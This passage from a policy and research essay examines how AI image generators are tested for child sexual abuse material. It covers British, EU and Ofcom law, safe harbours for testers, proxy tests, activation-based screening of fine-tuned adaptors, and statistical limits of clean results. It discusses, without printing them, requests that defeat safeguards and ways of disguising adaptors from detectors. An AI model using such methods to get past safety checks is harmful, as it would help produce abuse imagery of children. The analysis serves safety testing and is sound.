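Someone could steal the images from a direct test or send them to the wrong person, and even a fairly safe model can produce many of them. Comparing two versions that fail on 12 and 3 of the same 1,000 requests would create 15 illegal images. Stopping at the first failure would create only one, but wouldn't show much about whether the new version was an improvement. The conditions for legal protection should therefore depend on what the tester needs to find out. A company that only needs to know whether the ability exists has no reason to continue after the first failure.

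In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards against leaks and protect sensitive data, but it gave no technical details. Reasonable conditions would include an isolated machine with automatic backups switched off, a limit on the number of images and a record of everyone who opened them.

Promptly destroying the images a test produces reduces the chance of a leak, but it also prevents an inspector from checking whether the testers graded them correctly. American law may also require a company to keep an image that it has reported.

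One workable rule would be for the company to delete each image once a second authorised person had confirmed the grade, unless the law required it to keep the image. The company would keep a record of the model version, the score and the image's hash, which is a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise copies of a file. Organisations that search for CSAM could use the hash to find the image if it leaked.

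Testers also have to protect their notes. A list of requests that defeat a model's safeguards could be more dangerous than any single image, because an offender could use it to make many more. If the requests work on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, a leaked list could remain useful to offenders for years.

Under section 111, ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, and can change, suspend or withdraw it. They can charge fees to recover their costs, which the UK government expects to include monitoring. They can also make it an offence, punishable with a fine, for testers to break the conditions.

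The Act doesn't settle whether a tester who breaks a condition would also lose the defence. If every breach removed the defence, an employee who filed a form late could face a charge of making indecent images, but if none did, a company that was careless with the images might face only a fine. The regulations should treat a paperwork error differently from copying images to a personal laptop.

### The effect on staff

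Legal protection would allow companies to give more people a distressing job. The government has said its expert group will help support researchers' wellbeing, and Thorn already recommends psychological support for testers, but neither is an enforceable standard. The regulations could make support a condition of legal protection, for example by requiring companies to provide counselling and let staff leave the work without damaging their careers.

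Software can grade most of the outputs so that fewer people have to look at them. Someone still has to check its grading for mistakes, and people may need to look most closely at the borderline images that are hard for software to grade. Authorising bodies like the IWF to do this work would place more of it with analysts who already have training and experience, but those analysts would then have to view more images.

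These harms are a good reason to use direct tests only where a proxy can't answer the question, but they don't justify leaving testers without legal protection, because staff can come across illegal images by accident even in lawful tests. Staff who do need to get help and report what happened, and fear of prosecution discourages them from doing either.

### Whether a safe harbour mainly helps large companies

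Pfefferkorn has encountered the objection in Congress that making red-teaming legally safer would help "Big Tech" when it deserves punishment. She replies that tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so making those models safer benefits the public. The ability to test for CSAM also seems unlikely to have much commercial value.

The objection is stronger if a safe harbour protects more than the test. A company might argue that because it tested its model lawfully, it shouldn't be liable for releasing it. Lawmakers can prevent this by protecting the people who run the test and handle the images, while leaving the company fully liable for what it does with the result, including releasing the model after finding a serious failure.

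Smaller developers have a more practical worry, which is cost. Authorised testing may require secure machines, trained staff and psychological support, and in Britain the government may also charge a fee. A large company can absorb these costs, but a small one may decide to keep using proxies or not to test at all.

The British power offers a partial solution, because ministers could authorise a charity or a public laboratory to test models for companies that can't do it themselves. The government could also base the fee on a company's size or waive it for non-profit testers. However, a shared laboratory would have its own queue, and developers would again have to wait for someone else to tell them whether a fix had worked, which is the delay Rust-Smith described at Thorn. A slow test would still be better for a small developer than no test.

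## The view that voluntary testing is not enough

A safe harbour permits companies to test but doesn't require them to. When the British government announced its scheme for authorised testers in November 2025, the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan and asked the government to make testing compulsory. Other critics think testing by careful companies misses the main source of harm, because offenders can download and alter open-weight models.

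### The case for a legal duty to test

Rani Govender of the NSPCC said in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* that "to make a real difference for children, this cannot be optional." Govender wanted AI developers to have a duty to use the new testing scheme, so that protection against abuse became an essential part of product design.

On this view, permission to test helps only companies that want to test but are afraid to. Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that American law should change, but doubts that xAI wants a much safer model, given that Grok is supposed to be "unfiltered". This is one blogger's opinion of xAI's motives, but it is consistent with the company's record before the Grok episode.

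Testing costs money and can delay a launch, so a company that skips it may reach the market before a more careful rival. A duty to test that applied to both companies would remove this advantage.

Some companies also have ordinary business reasons for not testing. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, signed the industry principles in April 2024. In July, October and the following January, Thorn (2025) listed systematic red-teaming as work the company still had to do. In October, Metaphysic attributed the lack of progress to other priorities during a funding round, and it later said it had chosen to work on its training data first. A safe harbour wouldn't have changed either decision. The danger to children was probably small, since only employees could use Metaphysic's models and the studios supplied the training data, but a company with a riskier product could give the same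 reasons.

### What the signatories reported

Every company that adopted the 2024 principles also agreed to share its progress. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) compiles the companies' accounts of the year to April 2025 for Thorn.

| Company | What it reported about testing for CSAM and related material |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested 100% of its models, using its own child-safety experts and outside specialists; had no models that produced images, video or audio |
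| Google | Wrote over 19,000 hostile requests and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, covering text, images, video and audio |
| Meta | Red-teamed and systematically evaluated its models within legal limits; gave no figures |
| OpenAI | Stress-tested all its image, video, audio and text models; gave no figures |
| Mistral AI | Ran automated tests on its text and multimodal models; planned more red-teaming |
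| Metaphysic | Ran two trial exercises, but no consistent red-teaming |
| Invoke | Had no models of its own to test, but red-teamed its system for monitoring requests |
| Civitai | Had no models of its own to test |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Gave no account in the report's testing section; linked to their own transparency reports |

The three companies in the last row may have done testing, but they are harder to compare with the others. This is unfortunate in Stability AI's case because it develops image generators.

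Google's entry is the most informative, but even its figures measure only the amount of testing. It doesn't include how many of the 700,000 responses were harmful, so readers can't tell whether Google's models were safe or improved during the year. Anthropic's 100% means that every model had some kind of test, which could have been thorough or brief. None of the entries on testing gives a failure rate or describes a release delayed because of test results.

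Thorn didn't check any of this independently. It offered to compare each company's actions with its promises, but companies could decline. The report includes such comparisons on testing only for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. Civitai and Invoke had no models to test, so Thorn publicly assessed the testing of only two developers, neither of them among the largest.

The promises also leave gaps between companies. Mistral AI offered no image generator of its own and relied on one from a supplier that hadn't signed the principles. Its customers could therefore make images with a model that no signatory had promised to stress-test during development.

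Civitai runs a platform on which people share models, so its main task under the principles is to assess other people's models before hosting them. Thorn found in July 2024 that Civitai wasn't doing this and hadn't gone back to assess the models it already hosted. Civitai reported no further progress in October. By January 2025 it had removed 183 models optimised to generate CSAM and had detected over 252,000 requests that broke its rules, but Thorn still listed assessment before hosting as unfinished.

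Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, reports that the signatories together blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of abusive models from platforms. These results are worthwhile, but they come mainly from filtering and moderation. There is much less public evidence that the promises improved testing.

Even the counts of blocked requests depend on how well a company monitors for them, so weak monitoring can make a company look safer. Invoke had detected 73 prohibited requests by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025. In between, it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own. Some of the increase may come from the extra time or from more users, but a nearly 40-fold rise suggests that the earlier tool was missing many requests.

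### Cost, small developers and tests that become a formality

A duty modelled on the largest companies' programmes would be expensive. One person grading Google's 700,000 responses at ten seconds each would need about a year of full-time work. Software can reduce that work, but building it also costs money. Invoke, which had no models of its own to test, reported spending $224,000 on research and development for protective tools by January 2025.

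Small developers could reasonably ask for lighter duties. Exempting developers with few employees would be a mistake, though, because a handful of people can publish an image model that millions download. Basing the duty on what the model can do and how widely its developer plans to distribute it would make more sense. A three-person company would need to do very little testing for CSAM if its model writes weather reports, but a good deal if it publishes a realistic image generator, and it may then need help paying for the tests.

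The worry that testing will become a formality is harder to answer. A company could satisfy a vague duty to test by sending a model fifty easy requests and filing the results. Legislators can't require a standard test, because none exists. In a conference presentation on the difficulties of assessing models, Thorn listed a lack of scalable methods, the absence of standard test sets, legal ambiguity about red-teaming for images and video, and reliance on prompting. Reliance on prompting matters because a tester who only sends requests will find only the failures those requests trigger.

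Mistral AI's entry shows how little a company can do and still pass. Thorn saw no gap between Mistral's promise and its practice, although Mistral said it was still working to establish a cohesive process for red-teaming and evaluation. That assessment may have been fair for a company without an image generator, but it would be too generous for a riskier developer.

A legal duty could be more specific, requiring developers to keep detailed records of each test and have an outsider repeat part of it. Thorn's summary recommends independent evaluation because outsiders notice things that internal teams miss. The IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards, was also preparing a recommended practice on child safety in generative AI, and its working group voted to send the draft to ballot in September 2025. Even a fairly superficial compulsory test would leave a record that a regulator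 could later compare with how the product behaved. The risk that compulsory testing becomes a formality is therefore better addressed by writing the duty carefully than by keeping testing voluntary.

A government that made direct tests compulsory before giving testers legal protection would be ordering companies to risk committing a crime. Govender's proposal avoids this because it would require companies to use the authorisation scheme. Until that scheme is running, a duty to test in Britain could sensibly cover only lawful proxies for direct tests.

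### Where the material comes from

Critics who focus on open-weight models cite the IWF's finding that offenders mostly use models they run themselves. They argue that even excellent safeguards on a hosted service therefore have little effect, because most offenders would not have used that service anyway.

There appear to be no reliable public figures for the share of AI-generated CSAM that comes from open-weight models and the share that comes from mainstream services. The available evidence comes from organisations that see different parts of the problem:

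- **The IWF** searches the web, including dark-web forums where offenders exchange models and images, so it is well placed to find people who run their own models.
- **NCMEC** relies heavily on reports from technology companies, which can see how people use their services. An offender who generates images on a home computer won't appear in those reports unless the images later turn up on a platform or someone reports them.
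- **Hosting platforms** see requests made on their own sites. By October 2024, Civitai had detected about 100,000 that indicated attempts to make AI-generated CSAM. That shows considerable demand on an ordinary website, but blocked requests aren't images, and one persistent user can make hundreds.

Mainstream services can also produce a lot of CSAM when their safeguards are poor. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days. If just over a third of them met the legal definition of CSAM, they would equal in number all the AI-generated images and videos that the IWF confirmed as CSAM in 2025. The true share may have been much lower, but the comparison still casts doubt on the idea that mainstream services hardly matter.

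The two sources are also hard to separate, because many nudifying apps are hosted services built on an open-weight model. One person might count their output as coming from an open model, and another as coming from a commercial app.

Open-weight models probably account for most of the severe material that committed offenders make, including images of known victims. Mainstream services and apps may account for much of the sexualised imagery of ordinary children whose classmates or relatives have a photograph of them. Thorn wants companies and hotlines to report the user's request and the model used, when known, mainly to help police. Those details could also be used to replace these guesses with figures.

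### Testing models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models can test them before publishing. Thorn says they should apply the same safeguards they use for closed systems, including cleaning the training data and documenting tests for misuse.

Those tests can include fine-tuned copies where the law allows. Making models resist fine-tuning is a separate technical problem, but a developer that can't fix a dangerous model can still withhold its weights.

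Hosting sites can also screen models. By October 2024, Civitai had stopped over 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM. Invoke used a list of hashes from Thorn to block known problematic models. But a hash identifies a file that someone has already examined, so a newly fine-tuned model won't be on the list. To catch a new model, a host has to test it, or at least read its description and look at the sample images.

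Thorn found that model-sharing sites didn't always evaluate uploads in advance and that search engines didn't always remove abusive tools from their results. Better practice on ordinary sites can't eliminate the supply, because dark-web forums won't screen anything, but it would make abusive models harder to find for people who don't already know where to look. Nobody seems to have measured how many of them would give up looking.

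The importance of open-weight models is therefore a good reason to test them and screen the sites that distribute them, but it does little to justify exempting hosted services, especially after Grok.

### What European Union law requires

The EU has chosen to regulate what AI systems produce. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban certain systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images. Members of the European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and does not exempt systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cooley.

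A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to generate such material. A general-purpose system can also break the ban, but only if both of these conditions are true:

- The system's design, training, abilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and correct misuse that it observes or learns about.

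The ban doesn't expressly require testing, but it would be hard for a provider to be confident of complying without it. A provider needs to know whether a harmful outcome is reproducible, which a single attempt can't establish. According to the regulation's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), safeguards are adequate if they are state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider with no test results would have little evidence that its safeguards meet this standard.

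Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000, which is serious but much less likely to destroy the company than a fine of €35 million.

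How the ban applies to open-weight models will depend largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Leaving out a separate safety filter to generate CSAM with a downloaded model looks like a minor change, so the original developer could be responsible if the model had no other adequate protection. Fine-tuning on abuse images looks more significant, and responsibility would then fall on whoever released the altered model. But fine-tuning can be quick and cheap, and a regulator might not consider every instance significant. The recitals say that a provider's corrective measures should take account of how it released the system, including as open source, but they don't settle which changes are significant. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke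 från i dag* (2026).

The regulation gives testers only limited help. Under its recitals, the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence for people who act with a right to do so. But the regulation also leaves prosecutors free to apply criminal law. A developer can therefore be under strong pressure to test while its employees remain unsure whether a direct test is legal in their country.

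Enforcement may be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

A separate part of the AI Act does require testing, but of fewer models. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. Companies can use a code of practice to show compliance. Thorn, which contributed to the code, says it treats CSAM as a systemic risk. Image generators usually take far less computing power to train than the largest language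 models, so the testing requirement is likely to exclude many of the models that matter most for CSAM.

EU rules written specifically about child sexual abuse do not cover testing AI models before release. Temporary legislation lets messaging providers detect CSAM voluntarily until 2028, after an earlier version lapsed on 3 April 2026, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. A proposed permanent regulation would require online services to assess and reduce the risk that people misuse them, according to Digital Watch's *Online platforms face new EU duties on child protection*. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *EU splits child abuse draft law detection talks*, that negotiators had agreed to discuss compulsory detection separately. In June, negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the EU's criminal law to AI-generated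 abuse material, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*. Criminalising the material may make more testers worry about prosecution, but it doesn't require developers to test their models.

### What Ofcom's new rules require

Britain's latest rules are mostly about finding CSAM after someone shares it. Ofcom announced them on 16 November in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). They would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026).

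Large platforms will have to use tools that can detect previously unidentified CSAM, but only in content that users share publicly. More sites, including pornography services, will have to compare images with hashes of known CSAM, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. All platforms that host users' content will have to permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM or grooming children, with some exceptions, such as for victims.

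The duty to detect unseen material is the more useful one against AI, because a newly generated image has no hash on any list. It won't help with pictures that someone keeps on a computer or sends in a private message. Ofcom said it has no power under the Online Safety Act to make companies scan people's devices. It can order a company to use accredited software to look for CSAM, including in private messages, but it hasn't announced any accredited tools.

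None of these measures requires a developer to test whether its model can make CSAM. A platform could meet them all while offering an untested image generator, if it caught the illegal pictures users posted. Its existing duty to assess risk might still apply, but the Grok investigation showed that this duty doesn't cover every standalone tool.

| Rules | Duty to test a model | Duty to detect material |
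|---|---|---|
| EU ban on systems that generate CSAM | Not expressly, but compliance is difficult without testing | No general duty; providers need safeguards that correct known misuse |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Yes | No |
| EU temporary rules for messaging services | No | No; detection is voluntary |
| Ofcom's November 2026 rules | No | Yes, from February 2027 if Parliament approves |
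| British authorised-tester scheme | No; it would permit testing | No |

British law may soon cover AI services more directly. Ofcom is preparing rules linked to further legislation that includes generative AI services, according to Digital Watch's *UK's Ofcom prioritises child protection and AI moderation under Online Safety Act*. For now, a British developer can usually decline to test for CSAM without breaking a rule that specifically requires testing, though selling the untested product in the EU has become considerably riskier.

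## Whether proxy tests show what a model can produce

People who would limit testing to lawful proxies and people who want legal protection for direct tests disagree first about whether a developer can use a lawful test to predict how its model would respond to an unlawful request. If so, there is little reason to let anyone make abuse images, even under licence. Otherwise, a developer that relies on proxies may release a dangerous model that passed its tests.

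### Combining concepts learned separately

The case for proxy tests depends on compositionality, the ability to combine concepts learned separately. Thorn says in a footnote to its guidance for developers that if a model readily produces adult sexual content, readily depicts children and is generally good at combining concepts, that "may indicate" a high propensity to produce CSAM. A blunter version of the argument drops the third condition and assumes that the model can combine the two.

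Much of the evidence comes from toy experiments. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models on some of the eight possible combinations of shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), then tested whether they could produce the others. The models first memorised their training pictures, then learned to draw combinations that differed from them in one feature, and later those that differed in two.

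The ability to draw new combinations appeared suddenly because a picture is right only if every feature is right, so the success rates for the features multiply. If a model gets each of two features right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right 36% of the time. At 90% for each feature, it gets both right 81% of the time, which is more than double. A developer that tracks only the separate abilities may therefore be surprised by how quickly the combined ability improves.

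Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, much as doctors wouldn't apply a finding in mice directly to patients. They also describe a large model that failed unpredictably. It could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when they asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it changed the lighting or background instead.

Later research makes the inference more plausible but not certain. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) extends this kind of experiment to faces and synthetic video, and finds that the training objective matters, so two models trained on the same pictures may differ in what they can combine. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports evidence that trained models already encode combinations absent from their training data. If that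 is right, a model that fails to produce a combination on request may still have learned most of what it needs to produce it.

### Where the inference fails

*Learning by Analogy* (2025) formally defines a model as having compositional generalisation if it produces correct pictures for a strictly larger set of combinations than its training data contained. That set doesn't have to include every combination, so a model can be good at composing in general and still fail at the combination of concern.

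The presumption can therefore be too pessimistic. Abuse images may be a combination this model can't produce, like the panda, or the developer may have trained the model to avoid that combination without removing either ability. The model may also have seen too few examples of one concept, since Okawa and colleagues found that rare concepts took considerably more training to combine. If a developer wrongly presumes that its model can produce abuse images, it adds safeguards it didn't need, which is tolerable. But it also gets no credit for a fix that worked, so it has less reason to attempt one.

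The inference can also be too optimistic. If the training data included abuse images, the model may have learned from them directly, and its score on harmless combinations would be a poor measure of the danger. A test showing that a model is poor at drawing children also offers little reassurance if the model can edit images, because a user can upload a photograph of a child instead of having the model draw one.

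Even measuring how well a model combines harmless concepts is hard, because the tester has to know that the combination is new to the model. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) included a test request for a cow jumping over a candlestick. The researchers searched the captions in their own model's training data and found two that mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, but neither described one jumping over the other. They couldn't do the same for the large public model they used as a comparison, so they recorded its familiarity with the requests as unknown. An outside tester usually can't search the training data either, and may mistake a combination the model learned in training for a new one.

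Another approach is to test one harmless combination that resembles the illegal one as closely as possible. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used a child wearing glasses as the stand-in in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, which studied whether removing images of children from training data makes a model safer. They reasoned that glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see them as a child, without raising the same ethical problem.

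Pictures of children wearing glasses are a thoughtful choice of stand-in for CSAM, but nobody can say how good a stand-in they are. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that they can't lawfully check whether models treat the two alike. Their pictures nearly always show a face, many don't show a body, and any bodies are clothed, so the test doesn't cover pose or images without faces. A more complex stand-in might be closer to CSAM, but they expect that it would require training on larger datasets, since the unfiltered model has to be able to draw it.

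### Checking a model without making an image

A tester can avoid some of these problems by examining a model's internal activity instead of the images it generates. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed for platforms that host other people's models.

They studied adaptors, which are small files of changes to a finished model's parameters. Someone fine-tunes a model and shares only the changes, and other people apply them to their own copies. Users train hundreds of thousands of adaptors a month on Civitai alone, far too many for staff to test by requesting pictures from each, and requesting abuse images would be illegal anyway. Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted to know whether a platform could tell that somebody had trained an adaptor directly on abuse images. Their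 method, Gaussian probing, has four steps:

1. The tester applies the adaptor to the base model and gives it random noise, with no written request.
2. The model runs through its denoising steps (30 in these experiments) while software records its activations, the numbers passing through selected inner layers.
3. The software averages the activations over all the steps and over many samples of noise, which produces a fingerprint of the adaptor.
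4. A simple classifier, trained on fingerprints of adaptors whose content is known, labels the new one as ordinary, adult or CSAM.

In symbols, the fingerprint of an adaptor Δ is

Φ(Δ) = (1/*mT*) Σⱼ Σₜ *H*ₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

where *m* is the number of noise samples, *T* is the number of steps, νⱼ is one sample of noise and *H*ₜ is the set of activations at step *t*. A small change to a model's parameters shifts its activations roughly in proportion. If adaptors trained on similar content shift them in similar directions, a simple classifier should be able to tell the groups apart.

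Gaussian probing produces no image because it never runs the decoder, the separate component that turns the model's compressed representation of a picture into pixels. The researchers chose not to tune the noise to make the classifier more accurate, because tuned inputs might drift towards generating CSAM and a court might see that as intent. The model still does much of the computation needed to make a picture, so a company's lawyers should check how local law treats the intermediate data before anyone runs the test.

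The researchers first developed the method on lawful data, using adult pornography in place of CSAM. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images, such as landscapes, art and fashion, and 1,000 on pornography that they had screened for CSAM. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't use them to tell the two groups apart.

The researchers compared Gaussian probing with a baseline that classified adaptors from their raw numbers, without running the model. Both methods were almost perfect when the test adaptors came from the same datasets as the training ones. When the researchers held back entire datasets, the baseline did better than Gaussian probing on two of the three base models. But on those two models it could also distinguish one set of ordinary images from another, which suggests that it was partly recognising the datasets rather than what the pictures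 showed.

The researchers then tried about a thousand adaptors from Civitai. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen adult adaptor above a randomly chosen ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gaussian probing and the baseline both scored about 0.92. After the researchers altered the adaptors in a way that didn't change their behaviour, the baseline fell to 0.83 while Gaussian probing scored 0.94. The baseline had relied on differences in how people train adult adaptors, which an uploader could disguise.

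**Then the real thing.** Authorised organisations held the adaptors specialised for CSAM, and the researchers never possessed them or any abuse images.

| Base model | CSAM adaptors tested | Missed | Ordinary adaptors wrongly labelled CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 | 0 | under 1% |
| Middle | 34 | 0 | under 1% |
| Largest | 74 | 0 | 4.21% |

The method also labelled a few per cent of the adult adaptors as CSAM. Some of those labels may be correct, because the adaptors' makers could have included abuse images in the training data. The baseline did much worse on CSAM, scoring between 0.68 and 0.87, partly because it had few examples to learn from.

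These are impressive results for a screening tool, but a platform shouldn't treat a flag as proof. Suppose people upload 100,000 adaptors in a month, 100 of them are specialised for CSAM, and the method catches every one. If it also flags 1% of the rest, the platform gets about 1,100 flags, of which one in 11 is correct. If it flags 4.21% of the rest, about one flag in 43 is correct. Someone then has to investigate the flagged adaptors, and the obvious way is to see what they produce, which brings back the legal problem.

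Another limit is that the method detects only adaptors trained directly on the harmful category, not harmful abilities that arise when people combine models. The researchers tested it against one kind of disguise and expect others to exist. Training the classifier requires real CSAM adaptors, so a platform can't build its own without help from an authorised organisation. Computing and security constraints also limited the researchers to four noise samples per adaptor for the largest base model, compared with 512 for the others. Outsiders can't repeat the CSAM tests because the researchers withheld details that might help someone find the adaptors.

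Most importantly, Gaussian probing doesn't show whether a general-purpose model's safeguards work. It can find evidence that someone fine-tuned a model on abuse images, but a general model may be able to make them without that training. Its filters may also fail regardless of what the model has learned. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the method can be extended to models that haven't been fine-tuned. A classifier for those would need to learn from many general models, reliably labeled by whether they can produce CSAM, but determining that is the problem the classifier is meant to solve.

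### What a clean result proves

If testers make *n* independent attempts and see no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This follows from the rule that a tester needs about 3/*p* attempts to catch a failure that occurs at rate *p*. For example, if testers send a general image generator 3,000 independent requests and see no failures, the bound is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

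A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The true number could be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass a test like this less than one time in 20, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe.

The tests must also be independent. Testers often send the same request many times, because a generator draws a different picture each time. If they send 30 requests 100 times each, they have 3,000 images but may have learned about only 30 requests. In the worst case, where each request either always fails or never does, the upper bound is about 10% of requests, not 0.1%.

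The same arithmetic applies to the perfect scores for Gaussian probing. The method found all 18 adaptors for the smallest base model, but that result is consistent with missing up to 15% of such adaptors in future. For the other two base models, the bounds are about 8% and 4%. Even these figures assume that the adaptors were a random sample of those that offenders make, which nobody can confirm.

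### Why the bound doesn't cover offenders who adapt

The bound applies to requests like the ones in the test, but offenders don't choose their requests at random. They try things, notice what works and share it. If one in 100,000 of the requests testers might have sent would reliably defeat the safeguards, a random test of 3,000 requests would have a 97% chance of missing all such requests, but an offender who found one could defeat the safeguards every time by reusing it.

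Running more random trials cannot fix this. Testers can search for failures as offenders do, but a clean result then depends on how hard they searched, and the simple formula no longer applies. Creţu and colleagues make this limitation explicit by defining security against a particular attacker with a particular strategy. They measure difficulty by the number of attempts that attacker needs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

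A low number of attempts is enough to show that a defence is poor, but a high number doesn't show that it is good, because testers can't try every possible request and another strategy might need far fewer attempts. Offenders may also tolerate a slow process. Creţu and colleagues point out that waiting days for a result might still seem less risky to an offender than obtaining photographs of real abuse.

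This problem affects direct tests as much as proxies. An authorised tester who sent 3,000 unlawful requests and saw no failures would get the same 0.1% bound, which still wouldn't cover offenders who adapt. Legal protection would let testers directly measure what a model can produce, but not exhaustively.

### When the grader is wrong

A test with thousands of outputs usually needs software to grade them, and a clean result may only mean that the software missed the failures. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that didn't, and about two in three of the pictures it flagged contained no child.

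Random misses at that rate would barely change the statistics. If 3,000 trials produce no detected failures, using a grader that catches 94% of failures raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.100% to about 0.106%. Systematic misses are much worse. If a grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, such as images without a visible face, the test puts no bound on how often that kind occurs, however many trials the testers run.

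False alarms take up staff time. A grader that wrongly flags 35% of harmless pictures would send about 1,050 of 3,000 to a human reviewer, and a hurried reviewer may start dismissing the flags. Testers can choose a detector with fewer false alarms, but it will usually miss more of the pictures with children. One image-only detector in the study had a false alarm rate of about 11% and found 88% of the pictures with children.

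People don't always agree either. Creţu and colleagues left out 63 of the 10,000 pictures in their main set for comparing detectors because human labellers couldn't agree on them. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but those pictures are probably among the hardest, so the detectors may do slightly worse in practice. For their own generated images, the researchers asked people how confident they were that the picture showed a child in glasses, rather than asking for a yes or no. If people disagree about that, they will disagree more about whether a picture is sexually explicit.

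### The lack of shared test sets

Without a standard test, two companies can each report a 1% failure rate from tests that measure different things. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues list standardisation among 15 open research problems in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, and report that the filters that check requests and outputs have no public benchmark either. The Tech Coalition warns that a difference in failure counts means little unless the tests are comparable, and that companies' methods and scenarios may differ a great deal.

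Thorn has a collection of prompts and settings that it knows have produced CSAM from particular models, and it offers access on request. It recommends sorting image and video models into those that can't produce CSAM, those that produce it when asked, those that produce it without being asked, and those that someone has optimised to produce it. The collection can help show that a model belongs in one of the last three groups. Thorn says the collection can't provide assurance that a model belongs in the first group, which is what a developer preparing a release most wants.

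A shared set of lawful proxies would be easier to distribute, but if it were public, developers could train their models to pass it and offenders could see what it left out. Kale and colleagues add that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date as offenders change their methods, and that testers' requests may not resemble what offenders do. They also warn that a safety benchmark may measure a model's capability instead of its safety. A model could pass a child-safety test only because it draws most things poorly.

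The most practical answer is probably for an independent body to keep the test set secret, run it on every developer's models and replace part of it regularly. Developers would learn their scores and the general type of each failure, but not the requests. They would have to trust the body with unreleased models.

### Comparing proxies with direct tests

Researchers could find out how well proxy tests show what a model can produce by running proxy and direct tests on the same models. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for general image generators. Testers authorised under a scheme like Britain's could run one if the regulations allowed it, and the comparison might not need many illegal images.

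Researchers could take 20 models with a wide range of proxy scores and have a separate team test each one directly, without knowing those scores. Each direct test would stop at the first failure, meaning the first illegal image, so the study would produce about 20 such images at most. The number of attempts before the first failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the first failure came on the hundredth attempt, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 4,000 to one in 27. That is too imprecise to compare two similar versions of a model, but it would distinguish a model that fails constantly from one that almost never does.

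If the models that did badly on the proxies also did badly on the direct tests, developers could rely on proxies for most decisions, and governments could limit direct testing to occasional checks. If several models passed the proxies but failed the direct tests, the case for relying on proxies alone would be much weaker. If nearly every model failed the proxies but the direct tests showed large differences between them, that would confirm that proxies are a poor way to check whether a fix has worked. Even if 20 models passed both tests, the true rate of misleading passes could still be as high as 14%.

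The work on Gaussian probing is the closest to such a comparison so far, although it concerns adaptors. The lawful experiments with adult pornography correctly suggested that the researchers could detect harmful adaptors without generating anything, but were less reliable for choosing between methods. The baseline did better for two of the three base models on datasets that the classifiers hadn't seen, yet Gaussian probing did better for all three on real CSAM adaptors. A developer that had looked only at the first scores would probably have chosen the baseline, the weaker method. The researchers had already found the baseline's weakness through further checks on lawful data before they tested the real CSAM adaptors.

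## Whether test findings make the next version safer

Developers have to fix the failures that testing reveals, and Thorn's standard is that the next version should do better on the same request. Meeting it might take an afternoon's work on a filter or months of retraining, but the quick fixes are usually lost when someone downloads the model.

### From a finding to a release decision

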